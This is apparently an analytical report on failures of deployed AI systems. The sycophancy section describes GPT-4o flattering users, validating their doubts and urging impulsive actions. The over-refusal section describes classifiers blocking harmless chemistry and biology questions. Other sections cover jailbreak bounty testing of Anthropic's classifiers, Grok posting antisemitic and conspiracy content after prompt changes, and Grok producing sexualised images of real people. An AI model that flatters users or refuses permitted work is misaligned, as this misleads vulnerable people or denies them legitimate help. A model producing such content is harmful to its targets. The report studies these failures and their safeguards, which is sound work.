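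Later research supports a more limited role for the method. Experiments with PIPETTE suggest that many examples of similar attacks may give little protection against different strategies. More examples also can't help a classifier that lacks the information it needs, as Anthropic found with its output classifier. Sharma and colleagues recommend rapid response to supplement their classifiers, not replace them. Anthropic now checks conversations for jailbreaks afterward with slower, more powerful classifiers, which provide the detection that Peng and colleagues assumed.

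### Judging question and answer together

The older input and output classifiers checked the question and the answer separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that attackers had found exchanges in which neither part looked prohibited by itself. Such attacks can also make the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another. But the difference between the two suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's accuracy less.

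The researchers replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which rechecks the question and answer together as the answer is generated. It used about 50% more compute than the old pair, so they added a lightweight check to select which exchanges to send to the exchange classifier.

The check that needs less computation is a linear probe, which, like PIShield, classifies the model's activations. Claude already computes these activations to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. For an open model of similar design, the researchers estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with eight billion for a small separate classifier.

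If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

A high probe score only triggers a second check, so the probe's threshold can be low enough to catch nearly everything suspicious. On live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second check. The two checks together caught more attacks than either one alone, and more than a pair of separate classifiers, whose mistakes were more alike. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

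Having only one label for each exchange again complicates training the probe. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to describe a weapon. Ordinary training would train the probe to score the shared paragraph as half harmful. The researchers therefore weight each token's error by the exponential of its score, so low-scoring tokens have little effect on training, while a high score in a harmless exchange has a large effect. They also average the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word cannot stop an answer.

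### Comparing the four versions

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack four versions of the system. They counted a vulnerability as high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of eight prohibited questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Version | Cost relative to old pair | High-risk vulnerabilities | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
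| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

If the old pair of classifiers added about 24% to the cost of running the model, as in the 2025 study, the newest version would add less than 1%.

The improvement in security is less certain because the counts are small. If the first and last versions were equally vulnerable, there would still be about a 15% chance of finding no more than one of their 14 combined vulnerabilities in the last version. The questions and rewards also changed between rounds. Attackers spent about 1,700 hours on the newest version without finding a universal jailbreak. They had also failed to find a fully detailed one for the third version, but experts outside the bounty programme later found one using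 automated tools and considerable effort.

The paper compares the newest version's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 rate of 0.38%. However, its table shows that the old design has a refusal rate of 0.073% when run with newer training and thresholds, so the improvement from the new design is much smaller. The newest version also refuses slightly more than the two before it. Most of the apparent fall from 0.38% therefore comes from something other than the new design, such as better calibration or a different way of measuring.

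The 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the system scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without affecting users. It is the share of all requests that the system would have refused. Some of those may have been real attempts to get prohibited help, so the system would have mistakenly refused at most 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000.

### How a low average hides a high rate

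The over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests refused, depends heavily on which requests are tested. A random sample of live traffic shows the effect on the average user, though someone has to read the refused requests to decide which were harmless. Other tests concentrate on difficult cases. OR-Bench, which Sharma and colleagues used to help set their thresholds, contains harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and chemistry exams show how a classifier handles technical language.

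Sharma and colleagues tested the same chemical-weapons classifiers on several kinds of text.

| Test | Refusals due to the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% |
| Users' questions about chemistry, from WildChat | 3.4% |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad examination | 1.5% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level examination | 26.05% |

The rate for users' chemistry questions is nine times the average, and Claude refused another 3.6% of them without any classifier. The classifiers flagged over a quarter of the graduate-level questions. Sharma and colleagues attribute this mainly to a small classifier's limited knowledge, because larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes while catching the same share of attacks.

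The overall rate is an average of the rates for each group of users, weighted by the group's share of traffic. Suppose toxicologists send one request in 1,000 and the system wrongly refuses 30% of their requests, but only 0.02% of everyone else's:

0.001 × 30% + 0.999 × 0.02% ≈ 0.05%

Toxicologists would find the product almost unusable despite its low average refusal rate. At an average of 0.05%, a group that sent one in every 2,000 requests could have all of its requests refused.

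A random sample of 5,000 requests would contain only about five from these toxicologists, so an operator has to sample their requests separately. The operator should also count how many people are refused at least once. If the errors are independent, a chemist who asks 20 questions a day at a refusal rate of 3.4% has about an even chance of at least one refusal on any given day. Some chemists will stop using the product, which lowers the average refusal rate even though the classifier hasn't improved, so the operator should also watch whether particular groups are leaving.

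Constitutional classifiers may block requests from people whose work has nothing to do with the prohibited subject. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* explains that the classifiers check inputs and outputs for help with weapons, and that false positives occur. Anthropic warns users that encoded text can trigger the filters, including the identifiers that the version-control program Git gives to every change in a piece of software. Programmers paste these identifiers constantly. They probably trigger the filters because the classifiers also look for attempts to disguise a conversation. Sharma and colleagues had trained the input classifier to flag any attempt to set up a cipher, whatever the cipher contained.

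### Fable 5 and the biologists

Anthropic accepted a high rate of over-refusal when it released Claude Fable 5 in 2026. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company intentionally blocked almost all biology questions at launch because it judged that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. A blocked question goes to a less capable model, so the user usually still gets an answer, though it may be a worse one.

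NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) collects public posts from July in which users complained about blocked questions on metamorphosis, mitochondria and cancer research. The system notified users that its safeguards were "intentionally broad" and could also flag routine coding and cybersecurity work. The posts show that these blocks happened, but not how common they were.

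Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, with comments from experts inside and outside the company. It then generated new training data and retrained the classifier. On 7 August it announced that the update had reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. It did not publish the rate before or after the update. If 60% of biology questions had been switched before, 9% still would be. Anthropic also did not say how many harmful requests the new classifier misses, so outsiders cannot tell whether the update weakened security.

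The 85% figure is an average across different groups. Patients, students and doctors benefit most, because the changes concern everyday health questions, education and clinical work. Virologists may have noticed little change, because Anthropic still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design. The company says that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

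Another safeguard in Fable 5, which applied to work on developing frontier language models, was originally invisible to the people it affected. AI researchers objected when they learned of it. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic apologised, agreed to make the safeguard visible, and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Visibility matters for measurement as well as honesty, because users who receive a worse answer without notice can't report a false positive, and complaints will therefore undercount the safeguard's errors.

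Anthropic's main remedy for professionals is to make exceptions. Its earlier plan for protecting Claude allowed some users to work without the classifiers blocking them. It now has a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives life-science professionals access to some Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. The program can help the virologist without changing the threshold for everyone else, but only if it accepts her and covers the model she needs.

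Verifying that someone is a scientist does not establish what they intend to do. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that Anthropic does not know whether they were trying to make a weapon, since the same research can be used for a vaccine or a weapon. An operator that relaxes its filters for verified users therefore still has to review their use, and may cut off some who are innocent.

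## GPT-4o in April 2025: an update withdrawn within days

A deployed model can also fail without an attacker, a prohibited subject or a faulty filter. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. Flattery usually doesn't violate a content policy, but OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy.

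OpenAI published a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a more detailed one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. In the second, OpenAI acknowledges that besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, which could be dangerous for people who rely on it for personal advice.

### From release to rollback in five days

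OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Its *Model Release Notes* entry for 25 April mentions improvements in saving memories and solving scientific problems, and a more "proactive" manner. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. He soon admitted that it "glazes too much", slang for excessive praise, and promised a fix, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

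Users complained at once. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) recount in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that one user mockingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea had potential. Their New York Times investigation draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

OpenAI watched user feedback and its internal signals over the weekend. On Sunday, Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had made GPT-4o "too sycophant-y and annoying", although he thought parts of them were very good (Live Science, *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*, 2025). Late that night, OpenAI edited ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a roughly 24-hour rollback to the previous version of GPT-4o. Free users had the older version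 by Tuesday 29 April, and paying users were due to get it later that day.

### How several small changes could produce flattery

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to rate each answer on qualities such as correctness, adherence to the Model Spec and whether users like it. The model's final behaviour depends on how much weight each signal has.

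In the April update, OpenAI combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users can also favour agreeable answers in their ratings, so the new signal probably added to the problem. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the general risk that a model learns to exploit quirks in its human evaluators instead of improving its answers.

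Invented numbers show how harmless changes can add up. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while signals based on users' reactions give them 0.5 and 0.8. If w is the share of the total weight on users' reactions, training favours flattery when

0.5(1 − w) + 0.8w > 0.7(1 − w) + 0.5w

Training favours flattery over the honest answer when w is above 0.4. If w starts at zero and three changes each add 0.15, any one or two of them would leave the honest answer ahead, but all three would bring w to 0.45. Testing each change separately would not reveal their combined effect.

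OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and claims only that each change "may have played a part". It adds that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it has no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler diagnosis, that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Training the same model again without the ratings signal would test either explanation directly, but OpenAI has not published such an experiment. The mechanism is plausible, but how much each change contributed is unknown.

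### What OpenAI knew before the launch

Engineers had produced many candidate versions and narrowed them down to a handful. The one that OpenAI eventually released was known internally as HH.

| Check | What it covered | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to fixed prompts on subjects such as mathematics and coding, as well as chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, and high-stakes questions on subjects such as health | Among the best of the candidates |
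| Trial with a small share of users | Ratings, preferences between answers, and use of ChatGPT | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |
| Expert testers | How the model felt to experienced staff in conversation | Some thought it was slightly off |

OpenAI's release checks did not include an evaluation for sycophancy. The company had been studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not yet made that research part of its release process. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

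The user trial was an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. It was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had used thumbs-up ratings in both training and evaluating the model. If users give flattery more thumbs-up ratings, training will make the model more flattering, and the flattery will then help it pass the trial. The return rate has a similar weakness, since some people may come back for the flattery.

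As with refusal rates, an average over all users can hide serious harm to a few. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a trial with 10,000 users would include about seven such people, too few to noticeably change the average even if all seven had harmful conversations.

Accounts differ on how clearly the expert testers warned OpenAI. The company says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told The New York Times that the team had said HH felt off and was too eager to prolong conversations and validate users in extravagant language. Three employees said that the team created a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Both accounts could be true if that discussion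 never entered the formal test results, but OpenAI's statement would then leave out how specific the concern was.

OpenAI launched the update because users in the trial responded positively. The testers' only contrary evidence was a subjective impression, and no rule required the company to investigate it before the launch. OpenAI now says that launching the update was "the wrong call" and that the testers had noticed something its other checks could not measure.

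### An overnight edit and a full rollback

Willison (2025) compared the system prompts from before and after Sunday's edit. The edit replaced an instruction to match the user's "vibe" with one to engage "warmly yet honestly" and avoid flattery. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI initially attributed the problem to the system prompt from the launch. OpenAI later confirmed that the old wording was not the cause and that the edit was a workaround until the rollback was complete.

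The model had learned to flatter during training, so replacing the wording of its instructions was not a full repair. The new instructions had to counteract a tendency that was still there. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, made this point at the time.

| | System-prompt edit | Rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | In place about two days after the full release | Complete about four days after the full release |
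| Reach | Conversations under ChatGPT's system prompt | Everything the model update had changed |
| Side effects | Possible changes in tone where nothing was wrong | Loss of the update's improvements |
| Certainty | Low, because the trained tendency remained | High for behaviour new in the update, but no help with older faults |

Using both the prompt edit and the rollback was sensible, because the edit could reduce the harm while the rollback was under way. OpenAI says the edit mitigated much of the negative impact, but has published no measurements. The edit, written on a Sunday night, was also a new change to a live product, and such changes can cause failures, as a prompt edit to xAI's chatbot Grok later did.

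According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), system prompts are easy to modify but have a more limited effect than changes in training. The card also states that OpenAI adjusted the system prompt for the model that stayed in production. Users may therefore have received the earlier model with different instructions, which would make it harder to tell how much of any improvement came from the rollback.

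### What the rollback cost

OpenAI had combined the changes in a single trained model, so rolling it back to remove the flattery also removed the improvements in memory and scientific problem-solving. With smaller, separate updates, a rollback would discard fewer improvements, but the updates would need more testing, and some faults would still appear only when they were combined.

OpenAI went back only as far as the late-March version, which staff called GG. GG was also sycophantic, and Altman's complaint about the last couple of updates applied to both GG and HH. But OpenAI wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback therefore undid only the latest increase in sycophancy.

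Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases do not measure the effect of HH, the withdrawn update, which was in use for only a few days, or prove that sycophancy caused each crisis. But they show that fewer complaints about GG, the earlier version OpenAI restored, did not prove it was safe.

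A rollback can also disrupt applications that developers have adapted to the newer version. Suppose the developer of an email assistant shortens its system prompt because the new model needs fewer instructions. When the provider restores the old model, the shorter prompt runs on a version nobody has tested it with. A detector such as PIShield, which uses a model's internal activations, may need retraining because the same text can produce different activations in another version.

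The April 2025 update probably affected few applications outside OpenAI. Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported that the update was not yet available through the API, the interface that lets other software use the model, but The Decoder wrote that an API option called "chatgpt-4o-latest" still pointed to the newest ChatGPT model. OpenAI's notes support Neowin's account, since the March entry announces a release under that API name and the April entry does not mention the API. Developers can protect themselves by choosing a dated version, which does not change without warning, and testing a newer one before they switch.

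### Smaller stages and checks that can stop a launch

In a staged release, the operator gives a new version to a growing share of users and pauses between stages to look for problems. OpenAI's trial was a first stage, but the company then released the update to everyone in about two days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so a pause at 1% would still have given the update to about five million people. Public complaints began quickly, so a few days at that level might have revealed the problem while the other 99% kept the old version.

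A pause helps only if the operator collects the right information. Ratings and usage data had already been misleading, so OpenAI would have needed to read what users wrote. It promised to consider an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers give direct feedback before a launch. Volunteers can explain what bothers them, but they are probably more interested in the technology than the average user and may use it differently.

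A behavioural check can block a launch if the operator decides in advance what to measure, what result is unacceptable and who can stop the release. One possible test of sycophancy gives the model the same business plan twice, once as the user's own idea and once as a stranger's. The score is the share of plans that the model rates more favourably when they are presented as the user's.

Suppose this share rises from 10% in the old version to 15% in the new one. With 1,000 pairs per version, the increase is more than three times the standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. With 100 pairs, it is about one standard error and could easily be noise. The operator would also need a fixed limit on the share. If the only rule were that each version could be at most two points worse than the last, five updates could raise the share by ten points without breaking it.

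The testers' concern about HH could have led to such a test within days. A permanent veto would let testers hold up harmless changes over personal taste, but a short delay to investigate a specific concern does little harm. A system that makes no mathematical errors and blocks every weapons question can still give bad personal advice, so this kind of test has to be separate from the others.

### Which promises OpenAI kept

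In its second account, OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even if the evidence was qualitative and the user trial looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI did add the evaluations. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it scored answers to a fixed set of messages that could elicit sycophancy. On this test, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the slower reasoning model 0.040. In an early trial on live traffic, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

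These are large improvements, but OpenAI reported the figures itself and did not publish the underlying rate on live traffic. It also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. If the same scoring method produced the test results, they partly show how well the model learned to satisfy that method. Ratings by outside reviewers would be a better check.

OpenAI also extended its evaluations to other behaviour. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) includes a new test of emotional reliance. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimated how often the model would produce prohibited content in realistic traffic, but warned that traffic changes over time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* (2026) reports safety evaluations for an incremental update, including tests on mental health and separate tests for teenagers.

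It is harder to verify whether a behavioural problem can now block a launch, since outsiders rarely hear about launches that did not happen. The evidence for faster detection after release is stronger. In June 2025, OpenAI released an update to the model o4-mini that was meant to improve the length of its answers. It rolled the update back less than a week later because its own automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags, though this case did not involve sycophancy.

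OpenAI has only partly kept its promise to announce changes. Its release notes for 2026 describe small changes in tone, such as a March update to reduce teasers like "You'll never believe", but the entries for that update and several similar ones list no known limitations. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI accidentally reduced how long GPT-5.2 thought in its Extended setting. This change first appears in the notes on 4 February, when OpenAI restored the setting.

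A stranger case shows that rewards can still have effects that evaluations miss. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed the goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the investigation.

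The main source of the goblin mentions was a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. OpenAI had promised a choice of personalities after the GPT-4o episode, and the reward it used to train this one tended to favour answers that mentioned creatures. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so its answers averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other answers. The mentions then spread to answers without that personality. OpenAI thinks this happened partly because it reused answers from one stage of training as examples in another.

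OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before staff found the cause, so they added an instruction about the creatures to the prompt of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. As in April 2025, OpenAI used a prompt edit as a stopgap for a problem in training. Returning to the previous model would not have fully fixed the problem, since the habit had grown over several versions.

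### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

Many users were unhappy to lose GPT-4o when GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, found this to be the biggest complaint in a public question session with OpenAI. The company soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, some of whom told OpenAI that they preferred its warmth and needed more time to move their creative work to another model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), some had become attached to GPT-4o, which was known for its people-pleasing style.

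These reactions suggest that the April user trial measured a real preference. However, warmth differs from sycophancy, since a model can be friendly without praising a bad business plan. OpenAI tried to separate the two by adding controls for warmth and enthusiasm to later models.

Commercial pressure makes that separation harder. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, according to four employees. His message linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before year's end. A company can increase daily users without making its model more flattering, but HH had also brought users back more often.

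OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) reported that only 0.1% of users were choosing it each day by then. If that percentage includes free users, who could not choose GPT-4o, its share among people with access was higher. Among 500 million people, 0.1% would be half a million. TechRadar described renewed anger at the decision, and *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users were trying to recreate the model. OpenAI did not change the API at the time, so developers could still build on the models it had removed from ChatGPT.

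## Grok in 2025 and 2026: a prompt edit, an image feature and regulators

An edit to a system prompt reaches every user at once, so OpenAI could use one to reduce GPT-4o's flattery overnight, but a bad edit spreads just as fast. Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which now calls itself SpaceXAI. People can use Grok through a standalone app or website, and its account on Musk's social network X replies publicly to users' posts. In May and July 2025 that account posted offensive replies, and xAI attributed them to faulty instructions both times. A few months later, users were using Grok to turn photographs of real people into sexualised pictures.

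### An edit that got past review

In May 2025 the Grok account began bringing up the conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about other subjects. xAI said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the account's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May (reproduced in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*). The company said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated its internal policies (quoted by IT-Online).

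xAI's statement of 16 May gives a start time but no end time. If the fault was over by then, it lasted less than two days. xAI updated the chatbot but did not announce that it had suspended the account.

The replies were public, so users could see the problem as soon as it began. xAI's automated monitoring was apparently less useful, since the company promised a team that would watch around the clock for incidents its automated systems miss. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI also promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change. Whoever made the edit had bypassed the existing review process, and xAI promised further checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without a review.

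xAI did not disclose who made the edit or what it said. Grok produced a version of the instruction when users asked, but *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* points out that a chatbot is not a reliable source, because language models make things up. Outsiders could therefore confirm the strange replies but not their cause. xAI's explanation is plausible, since an added instruction could easily make a chatbot return to one subject in unrelated conversations, but it is much harder to check whether the edit was unauthorised.

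Engadget recalls that xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change in February 2025, before the May edit, after Grok briefly censored some sources. Two such edits in about three months suggest that employees could skip review at xAI and that the software did not enforce it. Grok had also questioned the historical consensus on the number of people killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI did not clarify whether the May edit had caused that too.

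### Retired instructions in new code

On 8 July 2025 the Grok account posted antisemitic comments, some of which praised Hitler. xAI later explained that an update to code that runs before the bot replies had unexpectedly restored instructions the company had already retired. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. It stayed live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. the next day.

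One of the retired instructions told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and another told it to understand the tone and context of a post. In its apology, reported in The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*, xAI said that the old code made Grok susceptible to existing posts by X users, including extremist ones. This resembles indirect injection in that strangers' text shaped the output. But the developer's own instructions seem to have encouraged Grok to model its replies on the posts, so no attacker had to override them.

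xAI's first response came through the Grok account itself. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes it as saying that xAI was removing the posts and had acted to block hate speech before Grok publishes anything. The statement credited X's users with helping the company to find problems quickly. That evening xAI also froze the account, although Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that people could still chat with Grok privately. xAI said afterwards that it had removed the old code and restructured the system, and it published the new system prompt.

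xAI's explanation changed over those few days. Its first statement mentioned updating the model. On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". In its final account, xAI attributed the failure to a code update that was independent of the underlying language model. These explanations can all be true, since an instruction to follow the tone of a post would make Grok too compliant. Still, the quoted instructions are fairly mild, and a model that responds to them by praising Hitler has a weakness of its own, so the code update may have triggered the failure without being its only cause.

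Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI also changed Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". That change came before the code update that xAI blames for the antisemitic posts, and nobody has called it unauthorised. Either change alone might have caused the posts, or it might have taken the two together.

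xAI could test the effect of each change by running the same users' posts through Grok four times: with both changes, with each one alone and with neither. Outsiders don't have the retired code, so they can only look for similar replies from the days between the two changes. Finding such replies would count against xAI's explanation.

### Reviewing everything the model receives

xAI's promise to publish its prompts had some value, because it let outsiders see the weekend change. But a published file does not prove that the running system uses the same text. In July the harmful lines came from other code, so a reviewer who approved every edit to the published prompt would have missed them. The review has to cover the assembled input, which is the complete text the model receives after every program has added its part.

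An operator can make review hard to skip by having the production system load only instructions that a second person has approved. The software can also hash the instructions in each request and raise an alarm if the hash matches no approved version. In May, such an alarm could have gone off at the first reply. In July, it would have worked only if the hash included the lines that the other code inserted.

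Emergencies need a faster process, as OpenAI's Sunday-night edit to ChatGPT's prompt showed. A reasonable exception is to let one person restore an earlier approved version immediately, but still require a second person to review any new wording before it goes live.

The May fault would also have been simple to test for. Before releasing an edit, the operator gives the new version ordinary posts about sport or cooking and counts the replies that bring up politics. If the edit makes the chatbot raise a political subject in 5% of such replies, 100 test replies will almost certainly include at least one that does.

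The same count works on live traffic. A classifier that judges each reply separately may not flag a remark about South Africa, but a sudden rise in such remarks is easy to detect, much as OpenAI could count its models' mentions of goblins.

A staged release reduces the damage from faults that tests miss. If xAI had applied the July update to 1% of replies and caught the fault within an hour, about 1/1,600 as many replies would have been affected as in a full release lasting 16 hours, assuming steady traffic.

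Approval rules stop only changes the company doesn't want. The instruction about politically incorrect claims was public, and xAI presumably approved it, so only testing its effects before release could have stopped it.

### Sexualised pictures of real people

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could upload a photograph of a real person and ask Grok to alter it. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that users needed only a picture and a few words to make Grok show people, including children, undressed or in sexualised positions.

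The user asked plainly for a prohibited image and the tool supplied it. No prompt injection was involved, and in many cases no jailbreak was either. The victim was usually a third party who had no part in the conversation. Warning the user or asking for confirmation therefore does little to protect the victim, because the user wants the image.

X first responded publicly by warning users. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes a statement from the start of January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. The warning may deter some people, but it does not change the tool, and the consequences come only after an image exists.

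Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting users, and X answered in time. Ofcom opened a formal investigation around 12 January, after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, according to Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship*.

Technical restrictions followed that month. Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026) reports that Ofcom confirmed X had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom says in its October 2026 update that the company also blocked people from using the standalone Grok service to generate or view images of real people in revealing clothing, such as bikinis.

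Later restrictions covered pornography more generally but applied only in Britain. People with UK internet addresses can no longer view, make or share pornographic images with standalone Grok's image tool. The company also stopped its "companion" chatbots, which play a character, from having sexually explicit conversations with UK users. Restricting by internet address does not stop someone abroad from altering a photograph of a person in Britain, although the January restriction on pictures of real people should still apply outside Britain.

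### What the checks found

In its own testing, Reuters found that Grok still generated sexualised images of people, even when the user said that the subjects had not consented. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* repeats this finding in October 2026 but does not give the number of attempts or the date of the test.

The finding shows that the safeguards had gaps, but without the number of attempts it doesn't show how large they were. A restriction that blocked nine requests in ten would still probably fail at least once in 30 attempts. The test also shows that the safeguards failed even when the user said the subject had not consented, which left no doubt about the violation and should have made refusal easy.

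Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and of an American politician on Grok's website. Guides to getting around the restrictions were also circulating publicly. The report covers images that were still accessible, some of which may date from before January. Even so, restricting new images while leaving old ones online fixes only part of the problem, because each copy continues to harm the person in it.

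Ofcom has planned the most systematic check. Digital Policy Alert lists a "behavioural audit" of X and of Grok on X for February and March 2026, in which Ofcom's researchers use Ofcom-controlled accounts and devices. Its October update does not report the results.

A good test would send the same varied requests, before and after a restriction, through every route to the image tool: the public account, the version inside X, the app and the website. It would use photographs of consenting adults. Researchers can't ethically test the safeguards for children by trying to make abusive images, so they have to rely on indirect measures, which leaves an important gap.

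### The figure of 23,000

Vergnolle writes that users generated and spread at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse on X. She takes the number from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and doesn't explain how the group arrived at it.

The method matters because nobody can look at every image on such a service, so figures of this kind usually come from a sample. As an illustration, suppose Grok had made 4.6 million images, and reviewers found 50 abusive ones in a random sample of 10,000:

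(50 / 10,000) × 4,600,000 = 23,000

Sampling error alone would give that estimate a 95% range of roughly 17,000 to 29,000, so "at least 23,000" would be too strong. But a sample of public posts would miss everything that users made privately, so the true number could be far higher.

The reviewers' judgement is another source of error, because they have to guess a person's age from a picture and decide whether the picture is sexual enough to count. Vergnolle calls the images child sexual abuse material without qualification, while Ofcom and the European Commission write that the content "may amount to" it. The number also excludes adults, so it can't serve as an estimate of how many people Grok's users harmed.

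Vergnolle cites press reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and the service had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the last quarter. Clubic reports that SpaceX put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in its stock market listing documents.

### What a regulator examines

A developer who investigates such a failure starts with the prohibited images and works back to the safeguard that failed to block them. Ofcom's job under the UK's Online Safety Act is to judge whether a company took appropriate steps. It says that it does not tell platforms which posts or accounts to remove (Mann (2026), in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*).

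| A developer asks | A regulator asks |
|---|---|
| Which requests still produce prohibited images? | Did the company assess the risk before it launched or changed the feature? |
| Which safeguard failed? | Were the safeguards proportionate to the risk? |
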